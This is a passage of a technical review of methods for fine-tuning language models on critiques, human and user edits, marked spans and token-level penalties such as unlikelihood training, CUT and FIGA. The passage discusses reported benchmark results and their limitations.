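In *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA trained a critic model and an editor model on a much larger scale. They recruited more than 7,000 annotators to write critiques of 2 to 10 sentences for 81,642 responses, which covered general topics, science, programming and languages other than English. Other annotators then edited 14,461 of the responses to follow the critiques. The team skipped responses that most of their critics had called perfect or useless, since these needed either no editing or replacing entirely. Early on, many editors ignored the critiques and changed whatever they disliked, so the team had those edits redone.

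After SFT on the human edits, the editor returned about 30% of responses unchanged, even when the critique described clear faults. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the loss. In the corrected Titanic answer, five of the six words are unchanged, so an editor that copies the whole answer still predicts most of the target correctly. They stopped the copying with reinforcement learning, using a reward model trained to score good edits above bad or missing ones. Training on lightly edited text may be weaker more generally because most of the target is unchanged, and in at least one experiment with marked spans, training on rewrites alone gave no gain.

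Critiques had a mixed effect on the quality of the edits. On Arena Hard, a set of difficult prompts, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B scored 85.0. After an SFT editor revised its responses, the score was 86.4 with critiques and 84.5 without them, but each score has a margin of error of about 1.5 points. On AlpacaEval, which has easier prompts, the edited responses scored 64.4 with critiques and 67.4 without them.

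Wang and colleagues then used the finished system to produce training targets. For each of about 22,000 prompts, Nemotron generated several drafts, the critic and editor improved them, and a separate model selected the best result. SFT on these results raised Llama-3.3-70B from 62.4 to 88.8 on Arena Hard, and Llama-3.1-8B from 18.3 to 55.5. Most of these gains probably came from imitating a stronger model, because Nemotron's unedited drafts already scored 85.0. Nemotron improved only from 85.0 to 88.4 when it was trained on the edited versions of its own drafts, and that gain includes the effect of selection. The best of 16 Nemotron responses, chosen by a reward model without any critiques or edits, scored 88.5.

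### Learning from users' own corrections

People who use a model to draft e-mails or reports often correct the drafts for their own purposes, which gives developers edits without having to pay annotators. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, worked out when SFT on such edits should succeed. Let D be the distance between the original model's distribution and the ideal one, and let γ be the lowest probability that a user turns a draft directly into the ideal response. If users consistently edit towards the ideal, the distance that remains after one edit is at most

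(1 − γ) D

SFT trains the model to imitate the edited responses, so the model keeps this remaining distance. At most a fifth of the original distance remains when γ = 0.8, but up to nine-tenths can remain when γ = 0.1. Collecting more edits of the same kind does not remove it.

Misra and colleagues tested this with Llama-3.1-8B as the writer and Qwen3-32B simulating users with hidden style preferences. Thorough users applied all their preferences when editing, while partial users applied only some at a time. After training, thorough users edited every model's output. The table shows how much they changed relative to the response's length, so lower is better. For the DPO rows, training used each edited text as the preferred response and the original draft as the rejected one.

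| Training | Summaries, thorough edits | Summaries, partial edits | E-mails, thorough edits | E-mails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| SFT on edits | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO on before-and-after pairs | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both losses together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

SFT worked better with thorough edits, as the theory predicts, and partial edits barely helped on summaries. The original draft is also useful because it shows the direction of the change even when the edit is incomplete, but DPO was not reliably better than SFT. The DPO models often repeated themselves until they reached the length limit, so the team cut off the repetition before measuring the results.

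### Edits that contain facts the model never saw

Misra and colleagues' simulated users changed drafts to suit their preferences, but real users also know things that the model does not. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, examined clinicians' edits to AI-drafted notes from 30,000 medical consultations. They estimate that more than 45% of the edited notes contain at least one change that the model's input does not support. For instance, a clinician might add a new laboratory result or something the patient said off the recording.

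Such an edit can be accurate and still be a bad target. The model never sees the laboratory result, so training on the edited note teaches it to make up plausible results. ILF has the same weakness because it removes the critique before training. A model can safely learn the date the Titanic sank from a rewrite, since the date is the same for everyone who asks. But a rewriter that learns one patient's blood pressure from a critique will put it into the target, and no model could have predicted it from the prompt.

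The clinicians' notes are private, so Jeong and colleagues built a test from 5,821 hospital stays in a public database. Three small models summarised each stay, and GPT-5.5 edited the summaries to be closer to the ones clinicians had written. The table shows how SFT on these edits affected first the overlap with medical terms in the clinicians' summaries, and second the accuracy against the patient's earlier notes, scored from 1 to 5.

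| Model | Overlap, before and after | Accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.23 → 0.36 | 2.32 → 2.14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.25 → 0.38 | 3.39 → 1.94 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.29 → 0.36 | 2.92 → 1.95 |

A developer who measured only the overlap would conclude that training had worked well.

To prevent the damage, Jeong and colleagues had GPT-5.5 break each edit into separate changes and check each one against the earlier notes. They undid the unsupported changes and trained on what remained. The models kept much of their gain in overlap and lost little or no accuracy. Nurse practitioners compared summaries of ten stays. They found the model trained on raw edits less faithful to the notes than the untrained model in eight cases, and the model trained on filtered edits at least as faithful as the untrained model in nine.

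In a sample of edits to Gemma's summaries, the GPT-5.5 filter matched clinicians' judgements 78% of the time on whether the notes supported a change. It was much worse at recognising changes that reflected one clinician's personal style, matching experts on only 13 of 25. Also removing the changes it labelled as personal style reduced the gain in overlap for Qwen and Llama, so some of them were probably improvements that any clinician would have wanted.

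## Penalising the individual words that a critique faults

When a developer trains a model on a rewrite, the training data includes the better words but not the faulty ones. To train on the faulty words directly, the developer needs a loss that lowers the probability of a single token, and a way to match a comment such as "The year is wrong" to the token "1913".

### The unlikelihood loss

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, introduced such a loss to stop models from repeating themselves. When their model always chose the most likely next token, 43% of the short word sequences in its output were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. They kept the maximum-likelihood loss on the human text and added a penalty for each token c that they wanted to make less likely:

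−log(1 − p(c))

The training first penalised tokens that had already appeared in the passage. It then also penalised phrases the model had repeated in its own output, and fewer than 1,500 updates with this second penalty greatly reduced the repetition.

The penalty is zero when p(c) is zero and grows without limit as p(c) approaches 1. Each gradient step lowers the token's raw score in proportion to p(c) and raises the other tokens' scores in proportion to their own probabilities. In the Titanic example, where "1913" has a probability of 0.25 and "1912" has 0.60, the step lowers the score of "1913" by 0.25, raises the score of "1912" by 0.20, and raises the scores of the remaining tokens by a total of 0.05.

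A simpler penalty is the SFT loss with its sign reversed, so that training minimises log p(c). The table compares how hard these two losses push a token down. It also includes the penalty for wrong answers in reinforcement learning, which Zhu, Xia and colleagues analysed.

| Probability of the token | Unlikelihood | Reversed SFT loss | Reinforcement learning penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
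| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The reversed SFT loss pushes hardest on tokens that the model would almost never write. It also has no minimum, so it can keep distorting the model long after the model has stopped making the error. The unlikelihood loss shrinks towards zero as the token becomes less likely. *Learning from others' mistakes* (Zhang, Dadkhahi and colleagues, 2024) tested the two losses on human-marked translation errors, and unlikelihood gave better translations in both language pairs.

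The weakness of unlikelihood is that it most heavily penalises the tokens the model is surest of. Suppose the model gives "in" a probability of 0.99 after "The Titanic sank". If a developer applies the loss to every word of "The Titanic sank in April 1913", the penalty is 4.61 for "in" and only 0.29 for "1913", so training would mostly damage the model's grammar. *Negative Self-Distillation* (Pei, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem with punctuation and spaces, where the loss can explode and destabilise training.

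Even when a penalty falls on the faulty word, it helps only if the freed probability goes to a better one. In the Titanic example, most of it goes to "1912". If "1914" had been the next most likely year, the model would have learned a new error. *Edits Without Abilities* (2026) describes this problem in a small vision-language model whose weights were edited to suppress particular tokens. In five of six tasks, removing one wrong token promoted the next wrong one.

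A written critique does not list the bad tokens, but unlikelihood training is still used where a program can identify them. *Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing* (2026), for example, applies it to tokens that would break the rules of a formal language.

### Finding the faulty words with false praise

Xu, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Reasons to Reject?*, proposed contrastive unlikelihood training (CUT), which uses the model itself to connect a critique to particular words. "1913" is a more likely word after the comment "The year is wrong" than after "Perfect", while "April" is about as likely after either. For each faulty response, CUT has four steps:

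1. Put the true critique in the prompt and compute the probability of every token in the response, p_critique.
2. Replace the critique with false praise and compute the probabilities again, p_praise.
3. Flag each token for which p_critique − λ · p_praise is above zero. Xu and colleagues set λ to 1.1 or 1.2.
4. Remove the comment, penalise the flagged tokens with the unlikelihood loss, and train on the rest as usual.

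With p for a token's probability when the prompt contains no comment, and N for the number of tokens, the loss is

L₁ = −(1/N) [ Σ log p + Σ α (p_critique)^γ log(1 − p) ]

The first sum is over the unflagged tokens and the second over the flagged ones. The settings α and γ control the strength of the penalty, which is larger for tokens that fit the critique well.

The table applies the test to two words of the faulty answer, with λ = 1.2 and invented probabilities.

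| Token | p_critique | p_praise | p_critique − 1.2 × p_praise | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "April" | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.16 | Train as usual |
| "1913" | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.30 | Penalise |

If this model gives "1913" a probability of 0.6 without any comment, the unweighted penalty is −log 0.4, or 0.92. With α = 0.5 and γ = 1, the weight is 0.45, which reduces the penalty to 0.41.

The test compares the ratio of the two probabilities with λ. If the model's predictions follow Bayes' rule, this ratio is the factor by which the token multiplies the odds that the response will receive the critique rather than praise. "1913" multiplies those odds by 1.8, and "April" leaves them unchanged. The test therefore tends to flag the point where an error begins. If a wrong name takes three tokens, the last two may be almost certain once the first appears, whichever comment is in the prompt. *GAW-PO* (2026),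 which gives separate weights to the tokens of rejected responses in preference training, similarly found that the largest weights were near the start of an error rather than on the words that followed from it.

With λ = 1.2, CUT also cannot flag a token whose probability after false praise is above 0.83, because p_critique would have to exceed 1 for the ratio to reach λ. A mistake the model is very confident about can therefore go unflagged, and the ordinary loss then reinforces it.

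CUT adds a second loss, L₂, which trains the model on good responses, as in SFT, and on faulty responses with their critiques in the prompt, as in the conditioning method described earlier. This probably also improves the detection of faulty words, since it teaches the model what kind of response each critique describes.

### CUT's results

The main experiment used only 1,317 critiques from an existing collection covering tasks such as word problems and commonsense reasoning. Xu and colleagues trained the 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA2, which had no instruction training, and LLaMA2-chat, which Meta had already trained as an assistant. The table shows their scores on AlpacaEval, which measure how often GPT-4 judges a model's answer better than that of DaVinci003, an older OpenAI model.

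| Training | LLaMA2-13B | LLaMA2-chat-13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.87 | 81.09 |
| Writing the response, then its critique | 7.11 | 33.21 |
| Conditioning on the critique | 10.22 | 36.67 |
| SFT on rewrites (ILF) | 4.01 | 79.31 |
| DPO on rewrites and originals | 3.11 | 83.22 |
| CUT | 61.06 | 90.73 |

CUT also raised LLaMA2-13B's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 36.3 to 49.3. The model's scores on three other benchmarks changed by about a point or less.

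Xu and colleagues then removed parts of the method. Training did not converge when they penalised every token in the faulty responses. When they removed L₁, which leaves the conditioning method, LLaMA2-chat's TruthfulQA score fell from 52.6 to 39.0. The score was 47.2 without the conditioning on critiques and 48.8 without the variable penalty weights.

In a further experiment, Xu and colleagues used CUT to train LLaMA2-chat on critiques of its own responses. In each round, the model answered 1,000 new instructions and GPT-4 criticised the answers. GPT-4 found nothing wrong with 713 of the first 1,000 answers, and the researchers discarded most of these because too many good examples made the results worse. The AlpacaEval score rose from 81.09 to 89.75 in the first round and 91.68 in the fourth, then fell to 90.68 in the fifth. They suggest that GPT-4's critiques were no longer accurate enough,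 or that the model lacked knowledge that critiques could not supply.

They also write that the first of these rounds worked better than training on the existing 1,317 critiques, but in their own results the first round scored 89.75 and the existing critiques scored 90.73. Four rounds of fresh responses improved on the existing critiques by less than a point. GPT-4 both wrote the critiques and judged the results in these rounds, so some of the improvement may reflect its particular preferences.

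The team tried to replace GPT-4 with a critic trained from the model itself. A critic trained on 5,000 of GPT-4's critiques raised the AlpacaEval score by 4.2 points, while one trained on 3,000 had little effect. When they added the original 1,317 critiques to the training data, the critic got worse and wrote comments such as "The original answer 100 is incorrect. The correct answer should be 100."

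### Whether the gap is real

CUT's 51-point lead over the best baseline on LLaMA2-13B probably reflects weak baselines more than CUT's strength. All 1,317 responses were faulty, and LLaMA2-13B had not been trained to follow instructions. ILF relied on this model to rewrite its training examples, which it could hardly have done well. The first baseline trained the model to write the faulty response before the critique, which may explain why LLaMA2-chat's score fell from 81 to 33. Critique fine-tuning, by contrast, trains only on the critique.

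Two useful comparisons are missing. Ordinary SFT on a similar number of good answers would show how much of the gain came from learning to answer instructions at all. Training only on the unflagged tokens would separate the effect of the penalty from the effect of no longer imitating the errors.

CUT's lead was much smaller with stronger baselines or more data. It was 7.5 points on LLaMA2-chat. On a summarisation task with 10,827 critiques, CUT scored 39.9 on a measure of overlap with reference summaries, compared with 38.5 for the first baseline.

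CUT also helped strong models less. The table shows its effect on six models that had already been through instruction training.

| Model | AlpacaEval, before and after | TruthfulQA, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-chat-7B | 71.4 → 86.9 | 43.7 → 51.4 |
| LLaMA2-chat-13B | 81.1 → 90.7 | 45.4 → 52.6 |
| LLaMA2-chat-70B | 92.7 → 93.0 | 53.1 → 55.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 69.3 → 82.8 | 55.5 → 57.6 |
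| Gemma-7B | 78.5 → 82.0 | 30.4 → 30.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 93.8 → 94.1 | 51.7 → 51.8 |

Llama-3-8B did not improve on either AlpacaEval or TruthfulQA. It had little room to improve on AlpacaEval, where it already beat DaVinci003 more than 90% of the time, but it had plenty of room on TruthfulQA.

GPT-4's preference for long answers may also have inflated the AlpacaEval scores. In a later experiment, Xu and colleagues trained one model with CUT and another with DPO on the same responses, and they give a few sample answers. When asked how US states got their names, the CUT model listed all 50, while the DPO model gave two examples.

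No independent team seems to have repeated the AlpacaEval comparison. *FaGeL* (2024) uses CUT for an agent that learns from people in a physical environment, and *Natural Language Fine-Tuning* (2024) cites CUT as a precursor, but neither repeats the comparison.

It is also unclear whether the flagged tokens are usually the faulty ones. Xu and colleagues illustrate the detection with a single capitalisation error, and their ablations show that it helps, but they did not compare the flagged tokens with errors marked by people. *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (2026) gives some reason for doubt. It measured how the probability of each token in 400 long reasoning traces changed when the prompt contained positive or negative information. The largest changes were mostly on words such as "The", "But", "So" and "Wait", and many of the same words changed under both kinds of prompt. This happened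 even when the prompts contained complete correct and incorrect solutions. Detection may work better when the critique names the exact mistake in a short answer, but it probably won't when the critique is a vague comment on a long one.

CUT also needs critiques that find fault. It worked poorly with the comments in UltraFeedback, a large public collection, because many of them praised the responses' strengths. It improved when Xu and colleagues had GPT-4 write new critiques of the same responses. *Text2Grad* (2025) avoids the detection problem by having a model mark good and bad spans while it writes the critique, but then uses the marks as rewards for reinforcement learning.

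### Comparing a response with its revision

An edit identifies the faulty words more directly. *Beyond Imitation* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) used this idea in a method called FIGA. Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-trained model, answered a large set of queries. The team kept the queries where a reward model scored Alpaca's answer low and an existing reference answer high. ChatGPT then revised Alpaca's answer to be closer to the reference, with as few changes as possible. This produced 17,333 pairs, with about half as many edits per answer as replacing it with the reference would have required.

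A standard algorithm for edit distance then finds the words that changed. FIGA trains on the original y and the revision y′ together:

L = −Σ w′ₜ log π_θ(y′ₜ | x, y′₁…y′ₜ₋₁) + Σ wₜ log π_θ(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)

The weight w′ is 1 for words that are new in the revision, and w is 0.5 for words that the revision removed or replaced. All other words have a weight of zero. In the Titanic example, the model learns to write "1912" and to avoid "1913", and the loss ignores the five words that stayed the same. Ignoring unchanged words avoids the copying that the HelpSteer3 editor learned from SFT on light edits.

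Guo and colleagues limit the second sum, the reversed SFT loss, by penalising a word only while its log-probability is above −0.6, a probability of about 0.55. They would penalise "1913" at a probability of 0.6 but not at 0.25.

The table gives each model's average over seven measures, which include TruthfulQA and a reward model's score.

| Training | Average |
|---|---|
| None (Alpaca-7B) | 31.7 |
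| SFT | 31.1 |
| DPO | 32.7 |
| PPO, with about 85,000 examples | 33.1 |
| FIGA | 34.9 |
| FIGA without the penalty | 34.2 |
| FIGA with a weight of 0.3 on unchanged words | 33.0 |
| FIGA penalising every removed or replaced word | 28.1 |

FIGA's average is 3.2 points above the starting model's, 3.8 above further SFT and 1.8 above PPO. The penalty contributes only 0.7 points. Almost all of that comes from TruthfulQA, where the score rose from 37.0 to 42.0, while gains and losses on the other measures roughly cancel out. TruthfulQA scores ranged from 22 to 42 across the methods, so this is weak evidence that the penalty helps. Most of FIGA's gain came from concentrating the ordinary loss on the words that changed.

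There is stronger evidence that penalising acceptable words does harm. When Guo and colleagues penalised every word that the revision had removed or replaced, the average score fell below the starting model's. Many of those words had nothing wrong with them. If a revision changes "began" to "started", edit distance flags "began" just as it would flag a wrong date.

### Token weights without critiques

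Most of the token-weighted supervised methods of 2025 and 2026 use no critiques and instead estimate each token's value from the model's own predictions, a second model or a test. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning* (2025), for instance, trains only on the tokens in a solution whose replacement leads to a wrong answer. Dynamic fine-tuning gives less weight to improbable tokens, and the *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026) describes using its anchored version on a model with 744 billion parameters.

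Weights based on token probability are a poor substitute for feedback on errors, because a low probability can mean either that a token is wrong or that it contains something the model has yet to learn. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that low-probability tokens can be hard reasoning steps or noise.

Most such methods also use only non-negative weights. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT*, point out that such a weight can weaken the push towards a token but never reverse it. Their method, SCALE, first runs ordinary SFT and freezes the result. It then learns whether to amplify, weaken or reverse the change SFT made for each token, by making the model's predictions more confident. SCALE beat dynamic fine-tuning by 1.9 to 6.1 points on mathematics across three models. But their analysis shows that greater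 confidence helps only where the model already favours the right answer; where the model favours a wrong one, SCALE would strengthen the error.

In *Forgetting*, Taheri, Taban and colleagues (2025) provide the clearest test of whether to penalise bad tokens or ignore them. They trained a reference model on part of their instruction data and compared its loss on each remaining token with the untrained model's. Tokens that had become much easier to predict counted as good, and the 30% whose loss had improved least counted as bad. The team applied the reversed SFT loss to the bad tokens, with a weight that rose from nearly zero to 0.25 during training. The table shows average scores on five benchmarks, over three training runs each.

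| Model | SFT on all tokens | Bad tokens ignored | Bad tokens penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 30.4 | 32.4 | 34.9 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 46.9 | 48.8 | 52.2 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 51.0 | 55.1 | 59.3 |

The averages varied by less than half a point between runs, so chance doesn't explain the differences. But the gains are probably too high, because Taheri and colleagues chose the penalty's weight based on results on the same benchmarks. With a small constant weight, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 49.6, less than a point higher than when the bad tokens were ignored. Nobody had judged these tokens to be wrong, so the result may not apply to errors named in a critique.

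The best-tested method close to CUT is negative self-distillation, by Pei and colleagues. The model answers a mathematics problem and writes an instruction that would lead to poor reasoning on it, such as an instruction to act as a careless reasoner. Two frozen copies of the starting model then compute the probability of each token in the answer, one with the instruction (p_neg) and one without it (p_ref). The penalty is

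max(0, p_neg − p_ref) / (2 − p)

where p is the current model's probability for the token. The first factor resembles CUT's test, except that it compares the bad prompt with a neutral one instead of with false praise. The denominator keeps the penalty from exceeding 1, which prevents the explosion on near-certain tokens. A KL-style term keeps the model close to its starting point, and without it training collapsed after about 120 steps.

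The average gain over seven mathematics benchmarks was 2.3 points for the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 4.0), 7.5 points for the 4-billion version (5.4 to 9.5) and 6.0 points for the 8-billion version (4.0 to 7.9). The method used no correct answers or human labels. A version of self-distillation that had the correct solutions gained about 1 point or less.

However, the penalty may not work by finding flaws in reasoning. When Pei and colleagues replaced the bad instruction with irrelevant Wikipedia articles, the 4-billion-parameter model gained nearly as much. With either kind of prompt, the penalty weighted stylistic words at least 2.6 times as heavily on average as task-related words. The trained model also wrote expressions such as "Wait" about twice as often. The main tests were run with Qwen3's built-in thinking mode off, so some of the gain may come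 from the model learning to check its work at greater length. Replacing the bad instruction with a real critique would bring the method closer to CUT, but Pei and colleagues did not try this.

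## Collecting and using marked spans and small edits

CUT has to infer from a written critique which words are at fault, and it can get this wrong. Annotators can instead highlight those words directly. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) collected such highlights, had a language model rewrite the passages people disliked, and trained the model on the versions before and after each change.

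### Marking passages and giving reasons

The responses were long answers to demanding questions about a document, such as a request to design a staff training programme based on a restaurant review. The documents were Yelp reviews, news articles, Wikipedia pages and research papers. GPT-4.1 wrote the questions, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote two answers to each.

In a pilot study, three annotators highlighted what they liked and disliked in 100 answers and explained each highlight in their own words. The team sorted these explanations into 20 reasons for liking a passage and 19 for disliking one. The reasons for disliking a passage include factual errors, misrepresenting the source, needless repetition, ignoring instructions and "I just disagree with it". Four new annotators then worked through pairs of answers in three steps:

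1. Highlight any passage they liked or disliked in either answer.
2. Tick every reason that applied to each highlight, with space to write in others.
3. Choose the better answer and explain the choice.

The dataset covers 277 answers, with 1,303 disliked spans, 145 liked spans and 5,520 ticked reasons. Each answer has an average of 4.7 disliked spans and 0.5 liked ones. The spans contain about 115,000 words in total, or 79 words each on average, so the average span covers several sentences.

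### What marking costs

Annotators took 455 seconds to mark and compare a pair of answers, and 419 seconds when they only chose the better one. Making about ten highlights and ticking forty reasons should take longer than the extra 36 seconds, so marking must have made the comparison quicker. CH-Wang and colleagues suggest that annotators already have to work out what is wrong with each answer when they compare two long ones, so writing it down adds little time.

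An earlier study, *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023), reported less favourable times and costs for marking. Workers earned $1.65 per question, which took them about six minutes whether they marked and corrected one answer or compared four. Marking therefore took about four times as long per answer as comparing, though it was still much quicker than writing an answer from scratch, which took about 15 minutes.

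A program can do some of the marking first. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) gave professional translators error marks from two automatic systems to correct. Correcting them took 12% less time than marking from scratch for Chinese–English and 2% less for English–German. It also brought the translators' marks closer to a more carefully checked set. The automatic systems found far fewer errors than people did, so the translators mostly added marks.

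### Disagreement and omission

CH-Wang and colleagues had all four annotators work on the same 100 items to measure how often they agreed. Fleiss' κ was 0.47 for which answer was better, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If both answers were equally likely to be chosen, this means two annotators picked the same one about 73% of the time. Agreement on the exact spans and reasons was negligible.

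The team interprets this variation as a sign of the range of human preferences, and as useful information for the model, rather than as real disagreement. Nobody had asked the annotators to mark every fault, so two people could mark different passages and still accept each other's marks. Showing annotators each other's marks would test this, but the team did not do so.

Riley and colleagues ran this test on translation errors. When translators marked the same translations independently, their marks overlapped by only 0.31 to 0.35, where 1 means identical. The table shows what translators did when they reviewed existing marks without knowing where the marks came from. The ranges cover the two language pairs, and the last column gives the new marks as a share of the existing ones.

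| Marks under review | Left unchanged | Changed | Deleted | New marks added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their own | 81–83% | 6–8% | 10–11% | 30–41% |
| Another translator's | 62–67% | 12–13% | 21–25% | 55–59% |
| False marks planted by the team | 13–25% | 4–5% | 71–82% | – |

Translators clearly often miss errors, since they found many new ones even in work they had already marked themselves. They accepted some marks out of deference, because they also let some planted marks stand. But they deleted planted marks about three times as often as another translator's marks, so they did agree with most of the real marks. Missed errors don't explain all the disagreement, because the overlap between separate sets of marks was still only 0.36 to 0.39 after review.

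Part of the remaining disagreement may be about where a span begins and ends. Wu and colleagues also found low agreement on exact boundaries, but their workers agreed 83% of the time on whether a part of a sentence was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent. About half of the parts had such a fault, so the workers would have agreed about 50% of the time by guessing. They agreed 92% of the time on whether a sentence contained a factual error.

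Omission is therefore a plausible but unproven explanation for CH-Wang and colleagues' data. Whether a translation is wrong is more objective than whether an answer is too wordy, so annotators reviewing each other's marks on matters of taste might delete more of them. The explanation matters for training because a mark that nobody else would endorse teaches the model one person's preferences.

### Rewriting one passage at a time

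The team turned the marks into training data as follows:

1. Give Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct its original answer, the source document and one annotator's complete set of marks and reasons.
2. Have it rewrite one disliked passage and output the whole answer again, keeping the other passages as they are except where the change requires an adjustment.
3. Repeat until it has dealt with every disliked passage.
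4. Check the size of the changes between versions, and generate the sequence again if a step changes several passages at once.

This produces a chain of versions a⁰, a¹, a², …, a*, where a⁰ is the original and a* the final version. Each version and the next form a training pair in which the later one is preferred. The 277 chains provide 1,303 such pairs.

For a short example, suppose an annotator marks both mentions of the year in an answer about the Titanic.

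| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| a⁰ | "The Titanic sank in April 1913. The 1913 disaster killed about 1,500 people." |
| a¹ | "The Titanic sank in April 1912. The 1913 disaster killed about 1,500 people." |
| a² | "The Titanic sank in April 1912. The 1912 disaster killed about 1,500 people." |

The stepwise pairs are a⁰ with a¹, and a¹ with a². But a¹ contradicts itself, so a reader might well prefer a⁰. CH-Wang and colleagues acknowledge this risk and point out that their method doesn't estimate how much each revision improves an answer.

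Misra and colleagues worked out when an edit does count as a proper comparison. Let q(y′ | x, y) be the probability that a user edits y into y′, and assume that

q(y′ | x, y) / q(y | x, y′) = π*(y′ | x) / π*(y | x)

where π* is the ideal policy. People then edit towards better text more often than away from it, in proportion to how much better it is. If the drafts come from the reference model, the probability that y′ is the edited version and y the draft, rather than the reverse, is

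σ( ( c(x, y) − c(x, y′) ) / β )

where c is the expected amount of editing a text needs. This has the same form as the reward model's loss in RLHF, with less editing meaning a higher reward. The chains don't meet these conditions. Only a⁰ is an ordinary sample from the model, and a rewriter who knows that a passage is bad will almost never make the reverse edit. The case for training on stepwise pairs is therefore empirical.

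### What the judges preferred

CH-Wang and colleagues compared seven variants of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They first trained the model with SFT on the 277 final versions, then trained the resulting model further on the various kinds of edit pair. The model trained on ordinary comparisons between two answers started from the original Llama instead.

Four people judged 263 pairs of answers to 40 new questions, and a GPT-4-based judge assessed 2,898 pairs for 138 questions. The table gives the results as chess-style Elo ratings, with a 95% confidence interval for each model's difference from the best model under human judgement.

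| Training | Human Elo | Difference from best | Model-judged Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1383 | −305 to −71 | 1355 |
| SFT on final versions | 1377 | −310 to −70 | 1353 |
| Ordinary comparisons | 1465 | −247 to −4 | 1376 |
| Original against first edit | 1525 | −183 to +52 | 1435 |
| Original against final version | 1612 | −155 to +52 | 1617 |
| 277 of the stepwise pairs | 1620 | −120 to +105 | 1602 |
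| All 1,303 stepwise pairs | 1634 | – | 1629 |

The 169-point gap between ordinary comparisons and stepwise pairs corresponds to winning 73% of the time, though the interval is wide, from 51% to 81%. The human judges made only 12 or 13 comparisons for each of the 21 possible pairings of models. The model judge found a much clearer gap between the same two methods. Neither the human judges nor the model judge could separate the last three rows.

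The comparison also somewhat favours the edit pairs, since training on them started from an SFT model and training on ordinary comparisons did not. SFT alone didn't improve the answers, but other researchers have found that DPO works better after an SFT stage.

CH-Wang and colleagues calculate that marking produces training pairs more than nine times as fast as comparing, because each pair of marked answers yields about ten training pairs. They caution that not all pairs are equally useful, and the ratings support this, since using 1,303 stepwise pairs instead of 277 added only 14 points. The improvement over ordinary comparisons is a better reason than the number of pairs to spend the 9% more time that marking takes.

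They also infer from the result with 277 pairs that marking a single passage per answer could be enough. But their rewriter was given all of an annotator's marks, and many of the 277 pairs came from late in a chain, where earlier steps had already improved both versions. The model trained on first edits is a closer match to marking one passage, and it did clearly worse according to the model judge, perhaps because it learned only from the first disliked passage.

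The most important missing comparison is with rewrites made without marks. Unguided rewriting accounted for about half of the gain in ILF's summaries, so it might have produced useful pairs here too. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much the human marks contributed.

### The same rewrites as pairs and as targets

SFT on the 277 final versions barely changed the model's score, which was 1383 before and 1377 after. Pairing the same final versions with the originals then raised the score to 1612. The model judge's ratings follow the same pattern.

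The loss functions may explain this. SFT raises the probability of every word in the rewrite, including the words kept from Llama's original. A pair loss such as DPO depends on the gap between the log-probabilities of the two versions, so the identical text before the first change cancels. In the Titanic example, "The Titanic sank in April" cancels, and the first words whose probabilities affect the loss are "1912" and "1913".

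CH-Wang and colleagues tried four pair losses and chose among them on separate validation data. For every kind of edit pair, the best was APO-down, from D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*. Let r⁺ and r⁻ be β log( π_θ / π_ref ) for the new and old versions, which measure how far training has changed each one's probability. The loss is

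σ(r⁺) − σ(r⁺ − r⁻)

At the start, both r⁺ and r⁻ are zero and the two terms push r⁺ equally in opposite directions, so the first update only makes the old version less likely. Later updates tend to make both versions less likely, with a larger drop for the old one. The loss that worked best was therefore not designed to make the rewrites more likely, which is consistent with SFT's failure. Ordinary DPO sometimes made the model degenerate on stepwise pairs, since making the old version less likely can do the same to the text it shares with the new one.

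Pairs also outperformed targets in a larger experiment without human marks. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues had GPT-4-turbo lightly revise Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to 32,000 prompts and, for comparison, write completely new ones. The table shows how many points the best of 18 checkpoints from each training run gained or lost on two versions of MixEval-Hard, a set of hard questions with known answers.

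| Preferred answer | Training | June 2024 version | August 2024 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revision of Llama's answer | SFT | +0.65 | +2.70 |
| Revision of Llama's answer | Best pair loss | +7.65 | +5.95 |
| New answer by GPT-4-turbo | SFT | +2.45 | +5.05 |
| New answer by GPT-4-turbo | Best pair loss | −1.20 | +2.25 |

A pair loss worked better than SFT for revisions, but SFT was better for new answers. A new answer differs from the old one in many ways unrelated to quality, and a model trained with a pair loss learns from all of them. However, the revisions were far from minimal, sharing 43% of their tokens with the originals, compared with 39% for two answers that Llama wrote independently.

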